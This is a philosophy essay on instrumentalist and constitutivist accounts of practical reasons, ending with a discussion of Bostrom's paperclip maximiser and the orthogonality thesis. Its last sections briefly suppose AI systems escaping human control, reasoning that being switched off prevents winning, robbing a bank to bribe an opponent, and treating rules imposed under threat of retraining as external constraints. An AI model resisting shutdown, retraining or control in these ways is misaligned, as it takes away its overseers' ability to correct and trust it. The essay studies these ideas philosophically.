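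Street and Smith disagree about whether the nature of an agent includes any particular desires. Street thinks it includes only the form of valuing, so an agent could value either suffering or kindness. Smith thinks an ideal agent must have a few particular desires, including some about other people. His argument is strongest for the desire not to corrupt one's own beliefs, which Caligula could acquire without releasing any prisoners. Caligula would have a reason to release them only if an ideal agent also had to care about other people's capacities, and he can deny this without contradicting himself. The oak planter could deny it too. She would probably be glad to keep her beliefs about soil and blight accurate, but she wouldn't see why this should commit her to sparing the village.

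## Someone unmoved by the means to her own ends: what instrumentalism assumes

The oak planter and Caligula disagree with constitutivists about a great deal, but both take the means to their ends. If acorns do better in autumn, the planter treats this as a reason to plant in autumn. Clara doesn't reason this way. She intends to hear her brother sing in Lisbon on Saturday, and she knows she will get there only if she decides this morning to book the last seat on the only flight. She can afford the ticket, she isn't afraid of flying, and she still wants to hear him. When a friend points out that there is no other way to get there, she agrees, but she doesn't see what this has to do with whether to book.

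Clara's case makes it less clear that instrumentalism assumes less than constitutivism. Instrumentalism seems to need only the ends people already have, whereas constitutivists have to defend a claim about what agency is. Clara has the end and knows that the flight serves it, but she lacks the step from "this serves my end" to "this counts in favour of doing it". If that step depends on a further desire, she may not have the desire. If it doesn't, instrumentalists accept at least one principle that holds whatever people want.

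### Giving her another desire

The philosopher James Dreier argues that a further desire wouldn't help someone who is unmoved by the means to her own ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument with a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he won't accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles persuades him to accept another premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion is true. The tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles could go on adding premises for ever without success, because the tortoise doesn't infer anything from the premises he accepts.

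Clara's case has the same structure:

1. Clara knows that booking is the only means to something she intends, and this doesn't move her to book.
2. Suppose she acquires a desire to take the means to her ends.
3. Booking the flight is now a means to satisfying that desire as well.
4. But Clara isn't moved by the fact that something is a means to what she wants, so this doesn't move her either.
5. A desire to satisfy the new desire would leave her in the same position, and so would any number of others.

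So whatever normally moves people from having an end to taking the means can't be another desire. This seems right, and it rules out the simplest instrumentalist explanation of what is wrong with Clara, that she lacks a desire most people have.

Dreier also thinks that accepting the means-end rule is a condition of being open to reasons at all, because nobody could give Clara a reason to do anything by pointing out what it would achieve. He infers that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental, but this doesn't follow. Someone who has promised to post a letter has to find a postbox, so she couldn't keep her promise if she never took the means to anything. Her reason to keep it might still come from the promise and not from anything she wants. The philosopher Troy Jollimore suggests that the tortoise may have an excellent reason to believe that the two sides are equal, even though he will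 never draw the inference. Similarly, Clara may have a reason to book that she can't respond to.

Peter Railton uses the regress against a sceptic who asks why she should be practically rational. He thinks she is asking whether being rational would serve her ends, so she already accepts the means-end rule. And the regress shows that she can't treat the rule as just another end, to keep or drop as she likes. According to the encyclopedia, Ralph Wedgwood objects that she could regard instrumental rationality as a capacity she has and still ask why she should use it, much as Enoch's shmagent asks why he should care about being an agent.

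### Could there be such a person?

An instrumentalist might reply that nobody is like Clara. Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason?*, considers the charge that instrumentalists rely on a norm that no desire supplies, and answers that there is no such norm. The encyclopedia lists him among the philosophers who think one cannot have an end without intending the means one believes necessary to it. On this view, if Clara doesn't intend to book, she doesn't really intend to go to the concert, even if she tells her friend she does. The instrumentalist then doesn't have to justify a norm of intending the necessary means to one's ends, because nobody could violate it.

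Korsgaard thinks this reply gives up too much. Her lecture *The Myth of Egoism* (1999) describes a woman who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, believing it is vodka. She is mistaken about the drink, but her action makes sense given what she believes, and nothing is wrong with her will. If everyone who seemed not to take the means to an end had either made a mistake like this or didn't have the end, the means-end rule would only describe how people behave. "You really ought to see a dentist about that tooth" would be a prediction that you would go if you understood the facts, not a recommendation.

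There also seem to be people who break the rule. A grieving man intends to keep his job and knows that he has to ring his employer today, but he doesn't pick up the phone. It would be odd to tell him that he never intended to keep the job. In a stranger example from John Broome, a hotel guest intends to live and knows that the hotel is on fire and that the window is the only way out, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. Finlay's view is easier to believe about this guest and Clara than about the grieving man, because nothing gets in their way. Perhaps Clara is too strange to count as having the end, but the grieving man isn't, and an instrumentalist still has to explain what has gone wrong with him.

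### A rule that can't stand alone

Korsgaard (1997) argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that neither of the two traditional explanations of the means-end rule works. Empiricists, who follow Hume, can't explain how the rule guides people, since on their view it only describes what people are moved to do. Rationalists treat the rule as a truth that reason discovers, but can't explain how that truth moves anyone. She concludes that the rule's force must come from the agent's own autonomy.

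According to the encyclopedia's account of this paper, she thinks willing an end just is committing oneself to realising it. A person who has that commitment has the end even if they don't keep the commitment, so people can fail to do what their ends require. The grieving man falls short of the standard he set himself when he resolved to keep his job. Clara also committed herself to the means when she decided to go to Lisbon, although she doesn't see it that way.

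One objection is that people sometimes have ends they haven't endorsed. A man may set out to buy cigarettes while seeing nothing good about smoking, and he is as incoherent as anyone else if he doesn't take the means. Korsgaard also argues that if timidity, idleness or depression always stopped someone from pursuing her ends, there would be nobody there to will anything. That may be true, but Clara is missing only one flight, and a threat that arises only from repeated failures doesn't explain what is wrong with a single failure.

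In the more recent *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard makes the problem for instrumentalists clearer by considering the advice to exercise if one wills to be healthy. This advice applies only to people with a suitable end, but the principle behind it, that people must take the means to the ends they will, binds every rational being unconditionally. If she is right, instrumentalists who say that all requirements depend on people's ends have overlooked the requirement they use to derive the others.

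The 1997 paper also contains a more ambitious argument, that there can be no requirement to take the means to one's ends unless some ends are required too. One way to see why is to suppose that the means-end rule were the only truth about reasons. The rule implies that if Clara has a reason to go to the concert, she has a reason to book the flight, but it doesn't imply that she has a reason to go to the concert. Because it only derives reasons from other reasons, on its own it would give nobody a reason to do anything.

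Instrumentalists have a good answer to this, which is that wanting something supplies the reason. On what the encyclopedia calls a desire-based theory, the fact that booking would help bring about something Clara wants is itself a reason to book, even if she isn't required to want it. So Korsgaard's argument doesn't establish that there are required ends, but it does show that instrumentalism contains a claim about where reasons come from as well as the rule about means. That claim needs a defence, because someone could ask why wanting to hear her brother should give Clara a reason, just as Enoch asks why the aim of agency should give anyone a reason.

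The means-end rule also doesn't require anyone to maximise. Korsgaard makes this point about egoists, who often call themselves instrumentalists but think that reason directs people to satisfy their own desires as fully as possible. Suppose an addict wants heroin now, although his other desires would be better satisfied without it. The rule requires him to take the means to his ends, but not to prefer the greatest total satisfaction to the heroin. Some egoists say that he doesn't "really" want heroin. Korsgaard replies that he obviously does, and that saying "really" assumes a view about what he ought to want. The oak planter has no other final ends to balance, so this problem doesn't arise for her. But the requirement to grow *as many* oaks as possible comes from her end, not from the rule. If she had wanted only enough oaks to fill one valley, instrumental reason would not require her to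 keep planting once the valley was full.

### What it takes to have an end

If neither a desire nor a separate truth about reasons explains the means-end rule, perhaps the rule is part of what it is to have an end. Sharon Street's account of valuing implies something like this, because on her view nobody values an end without also valuing the means she is fully aware are necessary to it. On that view, Clara doesn't value the concert. This would explain why giving Clara more desires didn't help, because she needed to start valuing something, which isn't the same as acquiring another desire.

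Even Street, who is as sympathetic as anyone to the idea that reasons come from a person's own values, relies on a claim about the nature of valuing. That claim applies to everyone who values anything, including Caligula and the planter. Street can still resist Smith by saying that her claim concerns only how people value things and doesn't imply that they value anything in particular. But she can't reject his proposal merely because it would apply to every possible agent, since her own standard does too.

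Street's account also leaves less room for failure than it seems to. The grieving man can fail only by not having the phone call in mind, or by valuing making it and still not making it. In the second case he has broken no rule about valuing, and she would need to explain what connects valuing the call with making it.

John Brunero (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's theory of instrumental rationality in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, and defends the requirement of means-end coherence that Bratman also accepts. The requirement covers only means that a person believes she must intend, so someone who intends to give money to a charity by posting a cheque isn't irrational if she doesn't also intend to put cash in the donation box. It also applies before anyone has done anything, whereas Tenenbaum takes instrumental rationality to be a relation between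 intentional actions. Brunero objects that he could decide to swim in a race tomorrow, know that he has to register online before the window closes, and fail to form the intention to register. He would already be irrational, although he hasn't taken any step towards the race. If that is right, the explanation of this kind of incoherence has to begin with intention, because the incoherence arises before there is any action whose constitutive aim could explain it.

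Brunero's own explanation, as Lee sets it out, is that beliefs and intentions have constitutive aims. Belief aims at truth, and intention aims at effective control of action. Clara intends to hear the concert, believes that she will hear it only if she intends to book, and doesn't intend to book. If she hears the concert anyway, because a neighbour with a small plane insists on taking her, then her belief was false. If her belief is true, she won't hear the concert, and her intention fails to produce the action it was for. So at least one of her attitudes must fail in its aim, and she can know this without knowing which one.

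Brunero doesn't think that these aims give anyone reasons. He compares an attitude's aim to a job description. The liver's job is to filter the blood, and a liver that doesn't is working badly, but this fact about livers doesn't give anybody a reason to do anything. He also thinks that part of intending something is feeling pressure to intend the necessary means when someone points them out. This pressure doesn't have to come from a belief about reasons. He therefore uses constitutive aims to explain why incoherence is irrational, but denies the part of Katsafanas's Success principle that turns aims into reasons.

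Brunero denies it partly because incoherence can be useful. In his example, Professor Henri Liable intends to get his new course certified, which requires contacting some administrators. His head of department is very good at detecting people's intentions and likes him for having this one. But Henri never gets round to things, and as long as he doesn't intend to contact anyone, he is less likely to have to do more work for the department. So he has a good reason to stay incoherent, and Brunero thinks it would be a mistake to insist that he ought to be coherent.

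A reason to be coherent would also have strange results for belief. Clara could become coherent by giving up her belief that she has to book. If she ought to be coherent, and there is some reason to do anything sufficient for what one ought to do, then she has a reason to give up this belief, even though all her evidence supports it and giving it up won't get her to Lisbon.

### Can she shrug it off?

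Lee objects that Brunero's theory makes incoherence too easy to dismiss. Calling someone irrational is a more personal criticism than saying that her liver is working badly. Clara can demand a justification, and Lee thinks her friend can give one, because Clara has broken a valid rule of reasoning that goes from "I shall hear the concert" and "booking is necessary for that" to "I shall book". Intentions aren't true or false, but people do or don't carry them out. If booking really is necessary, Clara can't carry out the intention to hear the concert without carrying out an intention to book. Lee thinks this makes the rule valid in much the same way as a rule of logic, where the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false.

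Lee replies to the case of Henri that a rule of reasoning doesn't become invalid because somebody profits from breaking it. If the head of department asks where the certification is, Henri can't very well answer that he is better off not getting it. On the objection about belief, Lee says that the person in Brunero's example needn't be incoherent, because he may still be looking for a better means. That may be so where the means is only sufficient, but it doesn't help with Clara, who has only one flight to choose from and is stipulated to be incoherent.

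Lee is right that the charge of irrationality is more serious than a remark about a liver, but it is less clear that he has found a reason to be coherent. He says everyone has such a reason because incoherence exposes people to fair criticism. But the criticism is fair only if Clara has already gone wrong in a way that matters, so the criticism can't be what makes coherence matter. Brunero can also accept that the rule is valid. The rule's validity means that Clara can't carry out her intention without booking, which she already knows.

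Lee says the rules of rationality bind Clara because she is a rational being. On his view, what those rules are depends on which ones survive challenge in the social practice of asking for and giving justifications. So although he rejects Brunero's account of constitutive aims, he too explains what is wrong with Clara partly by the kind of being she is. An instrumentalist who accepts either explanation accepts a claim about what it is to be an agent or to have an end, but she doesn't thereby accept that all agents share an end such as self-understanding.

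### What the constitutivist borrows

The means-end rule is a problem for constitutivists too, because they often rely on it. Velleman says that having an aim establishes a criterion of success, which yields a criterion of correctness. In his example, flipping a switch can be correct as a means to lighting a room. Katsafanas says that if you have an end, you should strive to fulfil it. In *Teleology and Normativity*, Silverstein argues that both combine a fact about an aim with the rule that people have reason to achieve their aims. Since this rule is already normative, he argues, neither has derived a reason from the nature of agency. Someone like Clara could agree that she has the constitutive aim of action and be as unmoved by it as she is by the flight to Lisbon.

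Appealing to the function of agency instead of its aim doesn't solve the problem. Silverstein says that a sociopath makes an excellent assassin, but nobody recommends being one, and he isn't criticizing his wife when he judges that she would be a terrible assassin. Similarly, calling someone a bad agent might only describe her.

Silverstein thinks constitutivists can close the gap with a theory of what reasons are. If action has a constitutive aim, then practical reasoning, which normally leads to action, has the same aim. That aim determines what question people are asking when they deliberate, and so which considerations bear on the answer. He proposes that reasons for action just are the considerations that figure in successful practical reasoning, that is, reasoning that achieves its aim. On this proposal, the aim matters because it is the aim of the activity that reasons belong to, not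 because people ought to pursue their aims in general.

Combined with Velleman's theory, this gives an explanation of Clara's reason. When she deliberates, she is trying to work out what it would make sense for her to do. Booking the flight makes sense given her plan to hear her brother, and letting the last seat go would be baffling. So her plan and the shortage of seats are reasons to book. Since taking the means to an end usually makes sense, this also explains why people generally have reason to follow the means-end rule, without presupposing that rule.

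The proposal has two drawbacks. First, to avoid circularity, it can't treat practical reasoning as reasoning about what one has reason to do. So when Clara wonders what reason she has to book, the constitutivist has to say that she is really deliberating about something else, such as what would be intelligible. Second, the proposal faces G. E. Moore's open question argument. Someone could agree that booking would make the most sense and still wonder whether she had any reason to do it, and that would seem to be a real question. Silverstein expects that constitutivists can answer this argument, but he doesn't try to do so there.

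Instrumentalists can similarly say that a reason for action just is a fact that helps explain why the action would serve one of the agent's ends. On this view, Clara has a reason to book but fails to recognise it. The view also faces Moore's argument. So instrumentalists need a theory of what reasons are as much as constitutivists do, and the need for one doesn't favour constitutivism.

### Putting the two theories together

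A constitutivist who doesn't want to defend a theory like Silverstein's could simply accept the instrumentalist's account of reasons and add a claim about what everyone aims at:

1. An agent has some reason to do whatever serves an aim she has.
2. Everyone who acts has aim G.
3. So everyone who acts has some reason to do whatever serves G.

The first premise is instrumentalist and the second is constitutivist. Katsafanas's argument has roughly this form, with Success as the first premise. An instrumentalist can accept the conclusion without conceding anything, because the reason still comes from one of the agent's aims. The two theories are therefore rivals only if there is no such aim, or if the constitutivist claims more for it than the instrumentalist allows.

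This changes the case of the oak planter. An instrumentalist had to say that she has no reason to spend an afternoon on reflection, because she wanted only oaks. But if she couldn't act without also aiming at self-understanding, and the afternoon would serve that aim, the instrumentalist has to say that she has some reason to spend it that way, even if she would never list self-understanding among her ends. The result depends on what the aim demands. On Velleman's version, people aim to do only what makes sense, and that aim still wouldn't require her to stop planting.

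A constitutivist who accepts this combination can no longer claim to have found the foundation of all reasons, since she takes the first premise from someone else and can't use the constitutive aim to explain it. Any problem with that premise also becomes a problem for her view. If every aim gives a reason, then a terrorist has some reason to plant a bomb and Caligula has some reason to build another dungeon.

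### What instrumentalists can still say

Instrumentalists can deny the second premise. The evidence that everyone who acts aims at self-understanding, or at overcoming resistance, is not strong, and Huddleston's thin definition of action requires neither aim. Clara's case doesn't weaken this reply, because it shows at most that having an end involves some disposition to take the means, which the planter amply has. That is far from showing that all agents share an end.

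Instrumentalists can also accept the aim and give it little weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a desire-based theory on which people ought to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest present desires for things in themselves, taken together. If the planter's wish to understand herself is faint and her wish for oaks is overwhelming, she has a reason to reflect, but ten oaks easily outweigh it. A constitutivist might object that the importance of a reason doesn't depend on the strength of a desire. But a constitutivist who got the reason by accepting the instrumentalist's first premise needs another account of its weight, and the fact that the planter can't lose the aim doesn't provide one.

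An instrumentalist could also treat means-end coherence as a requirement that gives no reasons. On this view, Clara has a reason to book because she wants to hear her brother. She is also incoherent, in that her attitudes fit together badly, but this gives her no additional reason. Dreier's regress does little harm to this view, because the means-end rule was never supposed to be one of Clara's reasons. The coherence requirement also gives Helen, the president who can't give up power, no reason to have her rival killed, although her desire for power may still give her one. Finally, the view blocks Katsafanas's suggestion that constitutivists could make do with a requirement to either give up an aim or take the means. Even if nobody could give up the aim of self-understanding, the planter who ignored it would be incoherent but would have no reason to stop.

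On this view, the instrumentalist still has to explain why incoherence seems to call for a response. Niko Kolodny's explanation is that when we tell people what rationality requires of them, we are pointing out what they already believe they have reason to do. This works for the grieving man, who thinks he ought to ring his employer, but not for Clara, who has no such belief. Brunero's explanation suits her better. The instrumentalist also has to keep the claim that desires give reasons, because if she gives that up as well, she is left with standards of coherence and no reasons for action. Some philosophers think this was Hume's position, and that he was a sceptic about practical reason rather than an instrumentalist.

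### Reasons that depend on neither

Instrumentalists and constitutivists both assume that reasons must come from something about the agent. Realists of the kind Korsgaard criticises reject this assumption. On a value-based theory, what people have reason to pursue depends on what is worth pursuing. The encyclopedia's example is a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which button will do it. On a desire-based theory, he ought to intend to press the button, whereas on a value-based theory he presumably has no reason to, however coherent that intention would make him. Clara has a reason to book if hearing her brother sing is worth the fare, and the planter might have a reason to reflect because understanding one's own life is worth an afternoon. The realist can therefore agree with the constitutivist that the planter has a reason to reflect, without claiming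 that she aims at self-understanding.

Korsgaard uses the regress against this view. Suppose Clara accepts as a fact that she ought to take the means to her ends, but asks why she should apply this fact to what she does. It won't help to tell her of a second fact, that she ought to apply the first. The realist can answer that a normative fact just is one that requires people to act, so anyone who still asks why she should act on it hasn't understood it.

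This is a reasonable answer to a question about what Clara ought to do, although it won't get her to book the flight. But nothing she could simply add to her beliefs or desires would do that, whichever theory was true, so the regress doesn't count against realism in particular. The realist's harder task, which Allen raised when he wanted to murder his uncle, is to explain what sort of fact it is that self-understanding is worth an afternoon to someone who cares only about oaks, and how that fact could move that person to put down the spade.

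## A paperclip maximiser: five ways to stand towards a constitutive aim

Nick Bostrom imagined a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It wants paperclips in the way that the oak planter wants oaks. A constitutivist's suggestion that the planter has been trying to understand herself all along is at least believable, because she is human and most people do try. This reason doesn't apply to the machine. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) warns against assuming that an artificial mind would share any human motives, and thinks it would be easier to build one that only counted the grains of sand on an island than one with human values. So if the machine has the constitutive aim of agency, this must be because nothing could act without that aim.

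### Skill at reaching goals

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The name comes from treating intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, where nearly every point stands for a possible agent.

The word "almost" covers some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent. It claims that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any other goal, and repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

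Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, not rationality in any richer sense. Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. Bostrom also allows that there may be moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, since the machine might lack the faculty needed to understand them. So the thesis leaves open whether the machine has a reason to do anything besides make paperclips, and a constitutivist can accept most of it.

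An agent can have a reason without recognising it, and can recognise it without being moved by it. If the bridge ahead has collapsed, a hiker has a reason to turn back even if she doesn't know about the collapse. Once someone tells her, she may still be too stubborn to turn back. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that even knowing many objective truths about what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do. Likewise, even if we proved that the machine had a reason to stop making paperclips, we couldn't conclude that it would stop, because it might not accept the proof, or might accept it and carry on.

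### One choice, five answers

Suppose the machine runs a factory and can permanently hand it over to a simple controller. The controller follows a fixed routine and never deliberates, so it uses less electricity and leaves more for the presses. This example and its numbers are illustrative and don't come from the literature.

- *Option A:* the machine hands over the factory, which then makes 100 units of paperclips. The machine never governs itself again.
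- *Option B:* the machine stays in charge. The factory makes 90 units, and the machine goes on governing itself.

The totals include every paperclip each option will ever produce, so they already account for any floods the machine would have foreseen or presses it would have mended. Suppose that the constitutive aim of action is self-governance. What the machine has reason to choose depends on how this aim relates to its goal, and there are at least five possibilities.

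*The aim is only a means.* Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would have reason to want some of the same things as means, such as staying in existence, though he adds that software agents needn't place much value on surviving as particular objects. Self-governance could be another such means, because a machine that can revise its plans will usually make more paperclips. In this case self-governance leads to fewer paperclips, so the machine has a reason to choose A and none to choose B. An instrumentalist who accepts the description of the machine will agree, and the machine will presumably choose A.

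*The aim gives a separate reason.* Let *w* be the weight of this reason, measured in paperclips. The reasons for A then weigh 100 and the reasons for B weigh 90 + *w*, so the machine has more reason to choose B if *w* is greater than 10. Nobody has shown how to work out *w*, and Katsafanas allows that constitutive reasons might be weak. A fixed *w* also matters less as the factory grows. If the totals were 1,000 and 900, *w* would have to be greater than 100.

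Suppose *w* is 50. The machine now has most reason to choose B, and if it is good at philosophy, it may well recognise this. But if it chooses by counting paperclips, it will still choose A, however large *w* is. It would choose B only if it included *w* in its own calculation, and then paperclips would no longer be the only thing it wanted for its own sake.

*The aim limits what counts as acting.* On a theory like Korsgaard's, self-governance is a condition that a movement has to meet to be an action at all, not something to weigh against paperclips. The condition doesn't rule out A, because the machine governs itself when it decides to hand over the factory. Afterwards the machine doesn't act, so the condition doesn't apply to it, just as it doesn't apply to people during the eight hours they sleep after taking a sleeping pill.

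To conclude from this condition that the machine should choose B, a constitutivist has to add that agents have a reason to remain agents, much as Smith says that an ideal agent would want to preserve her own capacities. If that reason can't be outweighed, the machine ought to choose B even if A would yield a million units. But the condition doesn't supply this reason. As a description, it separates the machine's actions from its other movements without implying that there should be more actions. *Agency's Constitutive Normativity* (2019) identifies a related tension in Korsgaard's theory, whose constitutive norms are supposed both to describe agency and to tell agents what to do.

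*Maximising already satisfies the aim.* The machine's plans fit together, it knows what it is doing and why, and no amount of reflection would change its mind. If self-governance requires nothing more, the machine governs itself perfectly when it works out that A yields more paperclips and chooses A for that reason. The aim may give it a reason to check its arithmetic, but not to choose B. The coffee drinker's relation to Velleman's aim of self-understanding was much the same.

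*The machine lacks the aim.* In that case it is not an agent in the constitutivist's sense, and constitutivism doesn't favour either option. On Silverstein's view, the machine has no more reason to choose B than a rock has. Leffler takes seriously the idea of beings that have practical reasons without being agents, so on his approach the machine might have a reason to choose A. Either way, it will hand over the factory, and unlike Enoch's shmagent, it needn't ask why it should be an agent.

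### A dilemma about maximisers

These possibilities suggest a dilemma for constitutivists who appeal to an aim:

1. A pure maximiser wants only one thing for its own sake.
2. Suppose the constitutive aim is a substantive end, which every agent wants for its own sake and which can conflict with the agent's other ends.
3. Then nothing that purely maximises paperclips is an agent.
4. Suppose instead that a pure maximiser of paperclips is an agent.
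5. Then either an agent can lack the aim, so that it isn't constitutive, or the aim is too thin to oppose the maximising.

Step 3 has one trivial exception, since a machine that maximised the constitutive aim itself would have that aim. The constitutivist seems to have no argument against what any other maximiser does. The aim of agency doesn't apply to a machine that isn't an agent. If the machine is an agent, either it needn't have the aim or the aim doesn't count against making paperclips.

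A constitutivist might reply that Bostrom's description is incomplete, since a machine that wanted paperclips far more than anything else, but also had a faint aim of governing itself, would behave almost exactly like his. This could be compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because agents could still differ in all their other goals. But a constitutivist who replies this way accepts step 3, and the reply is convincing only if a machine without the faint aim is impossible. The constitutivist would have to explain what such a machine would be unable to do. It could presumably still predict the price of steel, choose between suppliers and change its plans when a press broke down.

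A more promising reply is to deny that a constitutive standard has to be something the agent wants. On Smith's theory, an agent has a reason to do what its ideal counterpart would want, even if the agent itself doesn't want it. So the machine could be an agent that wants only paperclips and still have a reason not to interfere with other agents' capacities. Singh's proposal has a similar structure, because he derives the standard from a commitment that agents make in deliberating, not from one of their goals. The dilemma therefore applies to theories like Katsafanas's, on which every agent actually has the aim as a motive, but doesn't refute constitutivism in general.

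But constitutivists appealed to a universal aim partly to explain how a reason could move someone like Allen, who saw nothing wrong with killing his uncle. This way out loses that explanation if the machine's reason doesn't correspond to anything it wants. Smith must also still show that an ideal version of the machine would care about anyone else's capacities, which was the weakest step in his argument about Caligula.

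Korsgaard could say instead that agency comes in degrees and that the machine is a defective agent. But she would have to explain what is defective about a machine that never acts on impulse and always carries out its plans. Calling it a tyrant ruled by one desire seems no more accurate than it was for the oak planter.

### In what sense is it an agent?

People who doubt that any machine is an agent may find it easier to accept that this one isn't. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) points out that software engineers use "agent" for programs that carry out tasks autonomously, whereas philosophers are usually interested in intentional action and the mental states behind it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) suggests that present AI agents lack genuine agency as Frankfurt, Bratman and Velleman understand it, because they are not known to have the relevant mental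 states.

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) uses a thinner conception of agency, on which a system is an agent to the extent that it adapts its actions as if it had beliefs and goals. The paperclip machine would be an excellent agent in this sense, since it adapts to many situations in pursuit of one coherent goal. Doubts about machine minds don't remove the dilemma, because we can stipulate that the machine really has beliefs and intentions, and the constitutivist then has to say whether it is an agent.

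Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that the machine isn't an agent, on grounds unrelated to consciousness. On Sarma's view, a system is an agent only if norms can govern it. For that, it must be able to treat some boundaries as closed to trade-offs and to stop altogether when it is about to cross one. A system that chooses every step by maximising a single quantity can do neither. If accuracy adds 100 to its score, it will give up accuracy for 101 in user satisfaction. It also never stops, because when one option scores badly it moves on to the next best. Sarma concludes that such a system is an instrument, however sophisticated.

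This reasoning also applies to the weight *w*. If the machine counted self-governance as worth 50, it would choose B when A yielded 100 units but switch to A once A yielded 141. On Sarma's view, the machine would never have been responding to a norm.

That seems too strict. Most reasons are pro tanto, so responding to them well involves trading them off. Cummiskey's consequentialist weighs everything by well-being, and it would be odd to say that no norm governs her. Sarma could reply that an agent needs only *some* boundaries closed to trade-offs, but it isn't clear why a person who had none would stop being an agent.

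Sarma's main target is language models trained on human feedback. In this training, people compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a single score, and developers adjust the first model to raise that score. Sarma infers that the finished model can only maximise. But something shaped by a single measure need not pursue it. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet some of the humans it produced decide never to have children. Sarma answers that a refusal learned in training is still only a weighted part of the reward. Here Sarma seems to confuse how a system came about with how it now makes decisions. The argument fits Bostrom's imaginary paperclip machine, which chooses by comparing totals, better than it fits the models Sarma is writing about.

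*Against Coercion* (2026) is more optimistic about artificial agency. It argues that future systems could be agents that respond to reasons, and that such an agent would treat rules imposed under threat of retraining as external constraints, not as its own values. This is compatible with much of what Sarma says, because Sarma leaves open whether engineers could build a different kind of system that responds to norms. If the paperclip machine is only an instrument, it is no less dangerous, but on Sarma's account the people who build and use it are responsible for what it does.

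### Could it think better of its goal?

One might expect a machine this intelligent to realise that making paperclips isn't worth so much effort. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that people who fear a machine like Bostrom's use "intelligence" in two senses. Their claim that the machine would escape human control assumes general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while their claim that it could have any goal assumes only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. An agent with general intelligence can step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing, and people sometimes change their goals as a result.

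Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about such a system suppose it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but never that some things are more important than winning. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They ask why a system that can work out what matters for winning couldn't also work out that it should reflect on its goals.

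Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that it could. The machine might answer moral questions better than anyone alive and write the best papers in ethics. The orthogonality thesis is about what it wants, not what it can work out. If it wants only paperclips, it normally has no instrumental reason to change its goal to fit its moral conclusions, and it has a good instrumental reason not to. Dung compares it to a football player who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting this, he might join the other side, which would be bad for his original team.

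Dung's reply works as a claim about what the machine might do, because the machine can recognise a reason without being moved by it. But the reply doesn't show that the machine has no reason to change its goal. Dung considers only instrumental reasons, so a constitutivist can accept every step and still say that the machine ought to stop.

Müller and Cannon could also point out that people do give up things they wanted for their own sake. Dung suggests that people's true final goals may be basic drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This isn't very convincing, since a violinist can love playing for its own sake and later stop caring about it. Dung's other suggestion, that humans and machines may differ in this respect, is safer.

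Dung also rejects a more direct argument from intelligence to morality, set out by the mathematician Olle Häggström. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. It seems to follow that the machine would be motivated to act morally. Dung notes that many specialists share some of these assumptions. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of the philosophers who work on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the claim about motivation.

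Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Consider a professor who gives excellent lectures on ethics but never feels any inclination to act on them. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but they say she doesn't genuinely judge that she ought to do what she recommends, perhaps because she doesn't fully grasp what "ought" means. Similarly, a machine might announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and an internalist would conclude only that it hadn't made a sincere moral judgement. Internalism connects recognising a moral reason with being moved by it, but it doesn't make the machine more likely to do either.

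Dung finds some support for orthogonality in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify. The same methods can make systems very good at earning all sorts of rewards, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles endlessly because this earns points. Dung leaves open whether such methods could produce a system that is good at a wide range of real-world tasks whatever its reward.

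*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a capable machine could care only about paperclips. It argues that astronomically many steps might lead to a goal, and that an intelligent agent needs many values to pick out the few worth considering. A machine obsessed with paperclips would therefore be stuck in a very narrow niche. Dung says that a successful objection to orthogonality would have to show that certain abilities require certain goals, and this argument is an attempt to show that. But if it succeeds, it shows only that a capable machine would have several values, which need not include self-governance. It is also about what intelligence needs in practice, so it wouldn't show that anything is constitutive of agency.

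### Machines that respond to reasons

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, think designers should aim for machines that can question their ends. They start from the work of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who criticises the usual practice of giving machines fixed objectives because people find it very hard to specify exactly what they want. Russell would build machines that try to learn people's objectives and remain uncertain about them, which gives them an incentive to ask. Wright and Sparks object that people sometimes want things that aren't good. They argue that an autonomous machine should respond to normative reasons for adopting ends, though they don't claim that machines could be autonomous in Kant's sense.

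They also say that a machine that pursues pointless ends isn't really intelligent, however efficient it is. Bostrom could accept this usage and still worry about efficient machines. Their proposal depends on which theory of reasons is correct. If all reasons come from an agent's own ends, the paperclip machine already responds to every reason it has, and its designers can only give it different ends. If Smith is right, the machine has a reason to leave other agents' capacities alone and is ignoring that reason.

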